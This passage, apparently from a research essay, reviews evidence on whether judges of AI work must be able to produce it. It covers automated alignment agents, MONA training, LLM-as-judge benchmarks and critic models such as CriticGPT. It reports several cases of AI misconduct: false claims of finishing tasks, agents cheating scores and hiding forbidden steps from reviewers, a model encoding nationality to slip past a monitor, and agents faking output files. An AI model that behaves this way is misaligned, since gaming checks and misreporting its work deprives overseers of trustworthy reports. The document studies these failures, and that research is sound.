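- In "number go up" research, a measurement shows whether the work succeeded, such as how well a model predicts text from the internet.
- In ordinary empirical science, judges also have to decide whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. These are vaguer questions, but people can derive predictions from rival interpretations and test them. Mathematical checks help too.
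- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, judges can only think and argue. They reach a view, and no experiment or proof then shows them whether it was right.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record in conceptual research, because thoughtful people disagree about conceptual questions for so long. An abstract theory is not conceptual in his sense if it can be tested empirically. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it made predictions that physicists could test. Early proposals for overseeing AI through debate were conceptual until models became good enough for experiments.

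He hopes to automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to test and improve methods for evaluating conceptual research. He suspects that people can do this without major conceptual advances that they can't test. But he accepts that a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe to use, is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

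Bowkis and colleagues think this step could go badly wrong even if every individual result is correct. Ten studies that share a mistaken assumption about what their tests measure may provide little more evidence than one, as with Goldman's expert and his disciple. AI-written studies are likely to share such assumptions because the same model may have produced all of them.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Current models already give false assurances when a task is too hard. According to an OpenAI figure they cite, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Reviewers can still catch many of these errors easily, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will last as tasks get harder to check.

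### Research with and without a score

Two studies from 2026 show how much depends on having something to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. The behaviours included deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get round a model's safety training. Each copy proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a model for about half an hour and submitted the model for scoring.

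For each of three to five benchmarks $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement achieved on each benchmark, so a method that achieved 90% on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The top method for each behaviour also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

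Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method and together supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and each winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents also outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

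The main judging tasks in the study by Chen and colleagues were confirming that a method had not damaged the model's general abilities and ranking methods by score. A judge could do both without being able to devise any of the methods. But agents can cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. A good score also does not guarantee that a model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only a proxy for real-world misbehaviour, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

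Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model has changed. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

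They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and begun with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own early ones. But they dropped these ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". One of the two experiments was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and went wrong in similar ways.

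These judges had spent months on the same questions, so they were as well qualified as producers could be. The study therefore doesn't show whether someone without that experience could have judged the papers. The judges also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. The study covered only two questions, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

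The study's AI reviewers provide better evidence on whether judging a paper requires the ability to write one. The agents' own reviews never recommended accepting their papers, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. So a system that could not write an acceptable paper could still find real flaws in its work. It was worse at recognising which flaws mattered most, listing the serious ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

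### Rewarding only what the overseer can foresee

Even if overseers reject finished plans they can't follow, a system may learn to make bad plans look good. MONA, in which an overseer rewards each step by its expected usefulness, is meant to remove part of this incentive. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both.

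In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that a bad program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests it had not seen. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

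In the second experiment, the model first rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the same application named an English teacher, it warned that she had very little disposable income. The monitor almost never penalised these summaries. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.

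The third experiment used a simple grid world in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one of the blocks so it could score twice, but an agent trained with MONA did not. Even an overseer with fairly inaccurate estimates could produce good behaviour, although the agent then sometimes had to plan a few steps ahead for itself.

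The benefit disappeared when the overseer's approval depended on results. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model soon learned to hide the nationality in the summary again.

How much an overseer must be able to do depends on how he estimates a step's usefulness. In the strictest version, he works out how he would finish the task himself and approves a step only if it would help him do so. Training then requires an overseer who can produce a plan. Farquhar and colleagues consider this too restrictive, since evaluating a plan is in practice easier than generating and carrying it out. They usually prefer that the overseer estimate how useful a step will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next. This requires him to understand why the step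 helps, but not to be able to complete the plan himself.

Even this version gives up good plans whose value the overseer can't foresee, such as AlphaGo's 37th move. In open-ended research, he may give a low reward to an odd experiment that would have led to an important discovery. He could ask a research team or a prediction market for a better estimate, but he would have to trust them. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the model was cheating. He could also let the agent explain each step before he judges it. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that it may help the agent win approval for a bad step.

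## Measurements of whether judging ability follows producing ability

An overseer who estimates how much a step will help may or may not need to be able to finish the job himself. Experiments can test this if they record two results for each task: whether the judge could do it, and whether the judge's verdict on somebody else's attempt was right. The quantity to look at is the judge's accuracy on tasks he can't do, next to his accuracy on tasks he can:

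$$a_S = P(\text{right verdict} \mid \text{judge can do the task}), \qquad a_U = P(\text{right verdict} \mid \text{judge cannot}).$$

The production requirement predicts that $a_U$ will be no better than guessing.

Suppose the clerk at the vaccine depot tries to plan 100 different deliveries and succeeds with 40. He then judges someone else's plan for each of the 100. Half the plans for the 40 deliveries, and half for the other 60, would fail in the rainy season, which he can't discover by adding up distances. He judges correctly on 36 of the 40 deliveries he could plan (90%) and 45 of the 60 he couldn't (75%). If he tossed a coin, he would get 30 of those 60 right on average, and would get 45 or more right less than once in 5,000 attempts. Judging these plans therefore doesn't require the ability to produce a working one. If he had been right about only 30 of the 60, his results would be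 consistent with that requirement, although his overall accuracy of 66% would still look better than chance.

The fall from 90% to 75% is harder to interpret. The deliveries he couldn't plan are probably the harder ones, and their sheets may be harder to judge even for people who could have planned them. To learn whether his inability to plan makes his verdicts worse, an experimenter would have to give him what he would have gained by planning the deliveries and see whether he improves.

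Guessing also does better when the sheets are unbalanced. If 80% of them are sound, a clerk who approves everything is right 80% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judge agrees with the experts and $p_e$ is how often he would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Kappa is 0 for the clerk who approves everything and 1 for a perfect judge. In the example, assuming the clerk approves half of each group, it is 0.8 for the deliveries he could plan and 0.5 for the rest.

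### Judges that cannot answer the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, made almost exactly this comparison with language models. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance and a full reference answer to each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing test. They had to rewrite some of that test's reference answers, which GPT-4 had written, because 15 of the 40 were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered every question, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer and had to pick the right one. It could reason before deciding, and the researchers took the majority verdict of five attempts.

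The table gives each judge's kappa on this task, separating the questions it had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | No reference, had answered correctly | No reference, had answered wrongly | Human reference, had answered correctly | Human reference, had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
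| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge did much worse on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Phi-4 did no better than guessing. GPT-4o did somewhat better, with a kappa of 0.30. Ignoring ties, that means picking the right answer about 65% of the time, compared with 89% for a kappa of 0.78.

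Two features of the experiment weaken this leftover skill as evidence against the production requirement. Each model answered each question only once, so a judge that got a question wrong might have worked out the answer during one of its five attempts at judging. Many pairs were also easy to judge, because a strong model had written one answer and a weak model the other. The judges could sometimes rank two answers to a question they had got wrong, but they did little better than chance when they had to mark a single answer to such a question right or wrong, with kappas between 0.03 and 0.18.

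The human reference gives the judge the correct solution it would have had if it had solved the problem. With this reference, GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions it had got wrong, so the difficulty of those questions explains little of the original fall. Krumdick and colleagues also report that a small model with human references can judge better than GPT-4o without them, even on the same answers. These judges needed a correct solution, which someone else could supply.

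Results without a reference depend on the kind of question. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts in the first year. Anyone can check the arithmetic in an answer, but whether to spread the cost evenly over the two years depends on an accounting rule. A judge that doesn't know the rule has nothing to check that step against, whereas a clerk with a distance table and a 400 km limit has all the information he needs for his check.

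When GPT-4o worked out its own answer first and judged by comparison, its kappa rose to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly but fell to 0.16 on the others, presumably because it trusted its own mistake. References that the researchers had deliberately made wrong also misled the judges. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a wrong one. With GPT-4o's own answers, once humans had confirmed them, it was 0.61, close to the 0.69 they reached with human-written references. An overseer can therefore let a model write the reference, as long as somebody can tell whether the reference is right. For a plan that no human could have devised, this again raises the question of whether people can judge what they could not produce.

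These judges are old by 2026 standards. A newer model would answer more of the questions correctly, and so would probably judge more of them well, but that is little evidence of how well it would judge the questions it still couldn't answer.

### Scores that mix the two groups

Other studies show that models can judge poorly, but not whether this is because they can't solve the problem themselves. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model did the grading, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners. To test whether judging requires the ability to produce an answer, one would need to know whether the grader made its mistakes on the same points of law that it couldn't have answered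 itself.

To estimate how often a new model is right, developers can have an AI judge mark thousands of answers, have experts mark a few hundred of the same answers, and use the difference to correct the judge's average. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. Correcting the average also doesn't tell an overseer whether the judge's verdict on a particular plan is right.

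### What a model gains by checking its own answers

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a model can improve by checking its own work. The model verifies its answers, keeps the ones that pass or gives them more weight, and then trains on the result. The paper finds that improvement depends largely on a quantity it calls the generation-verification gap.

A simple version of the gap is the change in a model's accuracy when it filters its own answers. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it accepts 90% of the right ones and 45% of the wrong ones. That leaves 54 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

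Song and colleagues found that a variant of the gap grows steadily with a model's pre-training compute. This is encouraging for using larger models as judges, and it shows that judging isn't just producing again. But we can learn little from the gap about tasks the model can't do at all. If the model gets a question right in three attempts out of ten, filtering can pick out those three, but in a weak sense the model could already produce the answer. Even a perfect judge would reject every attempt at a question the model never gets right, leaving nothing to train on.

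*Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) starts from the conjecture that the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to verify solutions makes self-improvement possible. It treats the two abilities as separate quantities that change during training. On this view, a model should stop improving once it solves problems about as well as it verifies solutions, whether or not people can follow its answers by then.

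### Producing well and judging badly

Even if judging a plan requires the ability to produce one, a good producer can still be a bad judge, and some early evidence suggests that models often are. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared how well models of the time generated text and images with how well they understood them. They tested understanding by asking a model to choose the best of several candidate answers, or to answer questions about something it had just generated.

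The models sometimes outperformed humans at generating but consistently did worse on the measures of understanding. The two abilities were also less correlated in models than in people. West and colleagues point out that a person who can produce expert work can almost always understand it at a basic level. Employers rely on this when they promote a good engineer to review other engineers' designs. It is less safe to infer that a model can judge work well because it can produce good work, so a developer who wants an AI judge should test its judging directly.

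The models in that study are several generations old, and their particular weaknesses may have disappeared.

### Models as judges of plans

The earliest well-known experiments on plans also found models that produced answers but judged them badly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and STRIPS planning problems. Either GPT-4 itself or a reliable checking program criticised each answer before GPT-4 tried again. They report that performance collapsed when GPT-4 was its own critic and rose significantly with the program. Most of the gain remained when the program only told GPT-4 to try again, without explaining what was wrong, so the gain came mainly from generating and testing.

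A short program can check a STRIPS plan perfectly, but GPT-4 made mistakes when checking plans, even though it could sometimes produce correct ones. A given judge may be unreliable at a task even if the task is easy in the complexity-theory sense.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked models to judge in advance which of four planning methods to use for each task. The options were to follow a fixed plan, revise the plan after every step, split the task into subgoals, or try several candidate plans and keep the best. The tasks came from four benchmarks covering websites, household chores in a simulated world and software repairs. The researchers also ran all four methods on every task, so they knew which would have worked.

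On every benchmark, each of the three models would have done better by always using the best single method than by choosing a method itself. This comparison is a little harsh on the models, because the researchers identified the best method after seeing the results. Still, the models could carry out all four methods but ranked them badly. They chose based on the task description, before any plan existed, so the study doesn't show how well they would have compared finished plans.

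Oota and colleagues also found that when an agent received its own declared plan as text and then acted freely, it often didn't follow the plan. In the household tasks, only 21.5% to 27.4% of runs, depending on the model, carried out the declared steps in order. Plans of more than ten steps were almost never followed there, although few plans were that long. A judge who approves plans beforehand might therefore assess such a plan perfectly and still know little about what the agent will do. When the researchers built the plan's structure into the software that ran the agent, success in the household tasks rose from 48% to 92%.

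Results for more recent judges differ sharply between judging tasks. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected about 67,000 human labels on runs in which AI agents used ordinary computer programs. Each task had about nine subgoals, to be completed in order. For every step the agent took, the judge had to identify the subgoal the step was aimed at, then say whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it.

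The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, was nearly as good as a second human at recognising that a subgoal was complete, scoring 94.3 against 97.6. It did worse on progress (74.7 against 94.1) and worst on feasibility (61.9 against 91.6). The scores are macro-F1, which gives performance on "yes" and "no" cases equal weight, even when one answer is rarer. The human annotators marked feasibility as "no" in 15.3% of cases, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score about 46 on feasibility.

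This pattern fits the difference between confirming that a subgoal is complete and certifying that it isn't feasible. A completed subgoal is usually visible on the screen. To certify that a subgoal isn't feasible, the judge has to rule out every way of achieving it, including an option hidden in a menu that nobody has opened. More reasoning moved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of "not feasible" judgments further from the human figure, from 9.7% with no reasoning to 5.1% at the highest setting.

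Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. This may explain part of the difference, but independent human annotators agreed well about feasibility, with a kappa of 0.847. These annotators had passed a test of their skill with Linux, the operating system the agents used, so the study doesn't show whether somebody who couldn't use the software could have recognised what was impossible in it. Both the humans and the models judged runs that had already taken place, which is easier than judging a plan beforehand.

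Larger judges did better in this study, but the gains shrank as size increased. At the highest reasoning setting, the average score over the four questions was 75.7 for the smallest GPT-5.6 model, 80.9 for the middle one and 82.0 for the largest.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

If a judge's accuracy depends on its own ability, one remedy is to give it less to do. In *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks a user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the record of an agent's actions. A formal solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions hold, then combines the answers into a verdict.

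Their example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800, where the hotel booking must start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The model acting as judge has to extract the prices and dates, which doesn't require knowing how to plan a trip. The solver then finds that the $750 total is within the budget but that the hotel booking starts a day early.

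Zhou and colleagues tested this on agents that sometimes faked their results, for example by creating a false file after a task had failed. They used four sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both agents and judges. Without the solver, judges were 78% to 85% accurate on the smallest agent but only 62% to 71% on the largest. With the solver, accuracy stayed between 91% and 96% for every size of agent. The size of the judge made little difference, so the smallest judge could usually recognise deception by the largest agent.

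Accuracy here means agreement with the majority vote of three leading AI models, so a trick that fooled most of them would count as honest behaviour. In a separate comparison, one of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge. The solver helped much less there with ordinary safety failures and broken instructions than with deception. Accuracy on the safety and instruction benchmarks ranged from 64% to 84%, depending on the agent.

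Much of the gain probably came from asking the model small questions about the record and ignoring the agent's explanations, and the proof itself may have helped less. When Zhou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 write checking scripts in Python instead, accuracy on the deceptive agents was 70% to 80%, compared with 90% to 97% for the full method. They attribute the difference to the mathematical guarantees of formal proof, but once the facts of a finished run are fixed, a correct Python script would give the same verdict as the solver.

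Most of the remaining errors came from the language model, which misread the record or turned the request into the wrong conditions. The solver can't detect that a condition is missing. The method therefore reduces the skill a judge needs to confirm that a plan meets a stated standard, but choosing the standard is as hard as before.

### Players, students and programmers

In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players*, Aglioti and colleagues (2008) tested whether people who watch basketball can judge a shot as well as people who play it. They showed professional players, coaches, sports journalists and novices films of free throws that stopped at different moments, and asked whether the ball would go in. The players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than the novices, and also more accurately than the coaches and journalists, who had watched about as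 much basketball. The players' advantage appeared before the ball left the thrower's hands, so they seem to have been reading his body movements.

This is some of the best human evidence that being able to do something improves judgement of it before the outcome is known, because the comparison with coaches and journalists rules out the explanation that players have seen more throws. It shows that people who can produce have an advantage, but it doesn't show that other people judge no better than chance. Professional players may also have started with a better eye for movement. Their skill lies in executing a throw, whereas the production requirement is about devising a plan, and a route planner may have no bodily knowledge that a clerk lacks.

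*Unskilled and Unaware of It* by Kruger and Dunning (1999) seems to support the production requirement more directly. Kruger and Dunning gave students tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. They concluded that doing well at such tasks takes the same skills as recognising who has done well.

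Critics pointed out that statistical effects alone can produce much of this pattern. Suppose everybody guesses that they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose average is about the 12th, then overestimate themselves by about 53 points, while the top quarter, at about the 88th, underestimate themselves by about 23. The weakest students seem to have the least insight into their own ability, although nobody in this example has any. Luck adds to the effect, because people with very low scores on one test have often been unlucky, and their guesses don't reflect that.

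The criticism applies mainly to people's estimates of their own scores. Kruger and Dunning also had students from the top and bottom quarters return and grade grammar tests that other students had taken. The bottom quarter's grades matched the true scores less well. Neither self-flattery nor luck on the first test explains this, since luck would have made the two groups more alike. But marking a grammar question without an answer key is almost the same as answering it, so the result resembles GPT-4o's failure on the financial questions and isn't good evidence about plans that come with something to check.

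Programming is closer to overseers' work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete a task with a Python library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and the largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant group finished the task slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance.

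People who write code themselves run into errors and have to find the causes, so they plausibly learn to spot errors. The experiment suggests that practice at producing is a good way to learn to judge, but it doesn't show that it is the only way. Among the assistant's users, those who asked it for explanations did better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code, though they chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested from the start. The quiz came right after a single short task and didn't test whether anyone could judge a design too difficult for them to write.

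### Having once been able to produce

These experiments with people mostly measure what someone can do now, but many overseers once did the work and have since stopped. Sumner, for example, wrote the first version of Bun before approving a million lines he hadn't written. Aristotle thought citizens who had learned to play music as boys could judge it as men, after giving up playing.

If Aristotle is right, the production requirement should be amended to count past ability. A retired planner may now take too long to devise a route but still recognise a bad one at once, because he remembers where such routes go wrong. He would be a counterexample to the claim that a judge must be able to produce a comparable plan now, but not to the claim that a judge must once have been able to. The basketball study can't separate the two claims, because it compared current professionals with a mixed group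 of coaches and journalists. A better experiment would train people to plan, have some of them stop planning for a year, and then measure both their planning and their judging.

The difference matters because AI may take away the practice that today's judges learned from. According to an argument based on Aristotle's ethics, people acquire practical judgement by exercising it on particular cases, such as whom to hire or how severely to punish. As AI systems take over these decisions, people get fewer chances to practise, and their judgement declines, perhaps in private life as well. The argument applies even if the AI systems decide more fairly than people do.

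An overseer needs judgement about the work that AI has taken over, so it doesn't help to reply that fairer decisions for the people affected are worth some loss of skill among officials, or that people with more free time will exercise their judgement elsewhere. But the argument predicts a decline without measuring one, and it gives no estimate of how much practice is enough.

The argument also concerns practice at judging. A clerk who no longer plans routes still gets a good deal of this practice if he examines every sheet carefully and later hears how the delivery went, but he gets none if he signs whatever arrives, even if he used to be an excellent planner. His employer could check by slipping in a sheet with a known fault every few weeks and seeing whether the clerk signs it.

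## What critiques add to a weaker judge

A clerk who misses the fault on a sheet may still recognise it when somebody points it out. A *critique* points to a specific alleged flaw in a plan or answer. Suppose a planner claims that no round trip is shorter than his 371 km route. The clerk can't search millions of alternatives, but if a second planner gives him a 358 km route, he only has to add up thirteen distances to know that the claim is false.

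The critic, here the second planner, searches for a shorter route, and the clerk checks the route the planner finds. A shorter route proves the claim false, so the clerk can soundly reject the claim even though he could not have devised either route.

This works only if the clerk can verify the flaw quickly. He can confirm the missing clinic by telephoning the nurse, but he may have no quick way to show that a guess about the lower road in April is slightly too hopeful. The critic also has to find the flaw and be willing to report it, which is doubtful if the critic is a copy of the model that wrote the plan. And the clerk has to reject false critiques, for example by noticing if the 358 km route leaves out a village.

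### What a critic's silence is worth

When a critic reports no flaw, the clerk has a reason to sign only if the critic would probably have found a flaw if there were one. The calculation is the same as for the share of approved proposals that are good, with the critic's silence replacing the judge's approval. Suppose half of all sheets are flawed and critics never raise a false alarm. If a critic that catches 95% of flawed sheets reports nothing, the chance that the sheet is flawed falls from 50% to about 5%. If the critic catches only a third of flawed sheets, the chance is still 40%.

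*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 584 changes to real software, each with a known defect. The strongest systems found about 33% of the defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. Whoever approved the changes presumably missed these defects, so they may be harder to spot than most. Even so, a clean review from such a system doesn't guarantee that a change is free of defects.

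Asking several critics helps if they miss different flaws. Five independent critics that each catch a third of the flawed sheets would together miss only 13% of them, and if none of the five objected, the chance of a flaw would fall to about 12%. Five copies of one model are more like Goldman's expert and the disciples who repeat his views, so the fifth may add almost nothing. The catch rate can also fall if developers train the planner until the critic stops objecting.

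### Knowing that something is wrong and saying what

A critic could also stay silent about flaws it can detect. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They distinguished generating an answer, discriminating (telling whether an answer contains a flaw) and critiquing (stating the flaw in words). The models' main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the story was actually set in a video game.

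To compare the three abilities on one scale, they had a model write two answers to the same question and looked at how good the chosen answer was under different ways of choosing:

- $G$ is the average quality of the model's answers, with no choice made.
- $D$ is the quality of the answer that the model's own flaw score favours.
- $C$ is the quality of the answer that comes out better when the model criticises both and a person judges how valid and severe the critiques are.

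The gap $D - G$ measures how much answer quality improves when the model picks out its own better answers, and $C - G$ measures how much it improves when people choose with the help of the model's critiques. The gap of interest for oversight is $D - C$, which measures how much of the model's ability to recognise poor answers people do not get from reading its critiques. One measure of quality was how often the chosen answer beats an answer picked at random from the same two, counting half a win when they are the same answer. Choosing at random scores 50% and choosing perfectly scores 75%. If a model reached 62% with its flaw score and people reached 57% with its critiques, $D - C$ would be 5 percentage points.

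An overseer could still use the flaw score, but he would have to trust the model, as the clerk trusts Marta, because a score alone gives him nothing to check. The model might have found a flaw without reporting it, or it might be unable to put the flaw into words, just as people can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. Saunders and colleagues note that a model might also recognise a particular writer's style and guess that this writer makes more mistakes, without having found one.

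If $C$ is below $G$, training on human approval can go wrong more directly. The model can write good answers, but its critiques don't show people why the bad ones are bad, so human approval won't steer the model towards the good ones.

In the experiments, $D - G$ and $C - G$ were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The gap $D - C$ was positive for summaries and for a type of logic puzzle, but negative for addition and for reading-comprehension questions. It can be negative because a person discards invalid critiques, while the flaw score is used without that human check. For summaries, $D - C$ was about the same for small and large models, so increasing model size had not closed the gap between detecting flaws and describing them.

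A more encouraging result was that larger models got better at criticising their own summaries faster than those summaries got harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold. They had trained their models only to imitate people, and did not know whether the trend would continue if they used reinforcement learning to improve both the answers and the critiques.

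Another experiment tested whether model-written critiques helped people. Some labellers wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and others then looked for flaws. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help, and 45% of the time when shown up to eight model-written critiques. The share of their critiques that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), so they were not simply accepting whatever they saw. These labellers could also have written the summaries themselves, so the experiment shows that critiques help people search for flaws, but it is little evidence about how well people judge work they couldn't produce.

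### Critics that read code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved to a harder task in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, training a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote down what they had done. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the ratings became the training signal. Because a rater already knew what the bug was, he could recognise a good critique of it even if he would never have found the bug himself.

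In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and the code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. This is a good critique because anyone can confirm it by trying "/safedir-old".

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about fifty minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques,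 second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers, although this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the critiques because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

CriticGPT also invented bugs much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and a false one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the model's own work and contained fewer invented bugs. As in the van example, the model did most of the searching and the people mostly deleted things. They removed only some of the invented bugs, and the teams still reported more of them than people working alone.

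A less prominent experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing whether weak judges can assess work they could not do. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, only one of which passed the tests, and had twenty minutes to decide which, without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a passing solution but gave the critic only one attempt at each program. Critics may therefore need about as much computing effort as the models that write the solutions, and a critic that helps people find more flaws in ordinary code will not necessarily help them judge difficult code.

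The paper also suggests that a model's critiques can reveal flaws that its flaw score misses. The researchers trained separate models just to say whether somebody had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

Recent reviewers face the same choice between missing flaws and inventing them. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own system with commercial coding agents. With two of the models tested, Anthropic's Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the known issues, but only 7% or 8% of its comments matched one, so a programmer would read about thirteen comments for each match. OpenAI's Codex wrote far fewer comments, and about 28% of them matched, but it found only 5% of the known issues. OpenCodeReview's system found 12% to 20% of the issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched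 one. *CR-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of the benchmark with 584 defects, reports that having the reviewer reflect on its own attempts finds more defects but produces more noise.

These percentages depend on how complete the list of known issues is, since a comment about a real but unlisted problem counts as a false alarm. They also depend on the standard used to judge the program. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that if a program's written description doesn't settle what a value should be, a critic's score depends on the benchmark as much as on the critic.

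### Training critics without a stronger teacher

A critic can be trained by rewarding it when its advice leads the producer to a better answer. According to *Critique-RL* (2025), this makes critics more helpful but leaves them poor at telling good answers from bad ones, and training can collapse. That weakness matters to an overseer, who mostly wants to know whether to approve a plan. A critic that tells every planner to check the river crossing again may improve many plans without ever identifying a bad one. *Critique-RL* trains critics in two stages to improve both their advice and their ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

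A critic does not have to be as capable as the producer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model revises them. Training uses a critique only if

$$r_{\text{out}} \cdot r_{\text{rub}} = 1,$$

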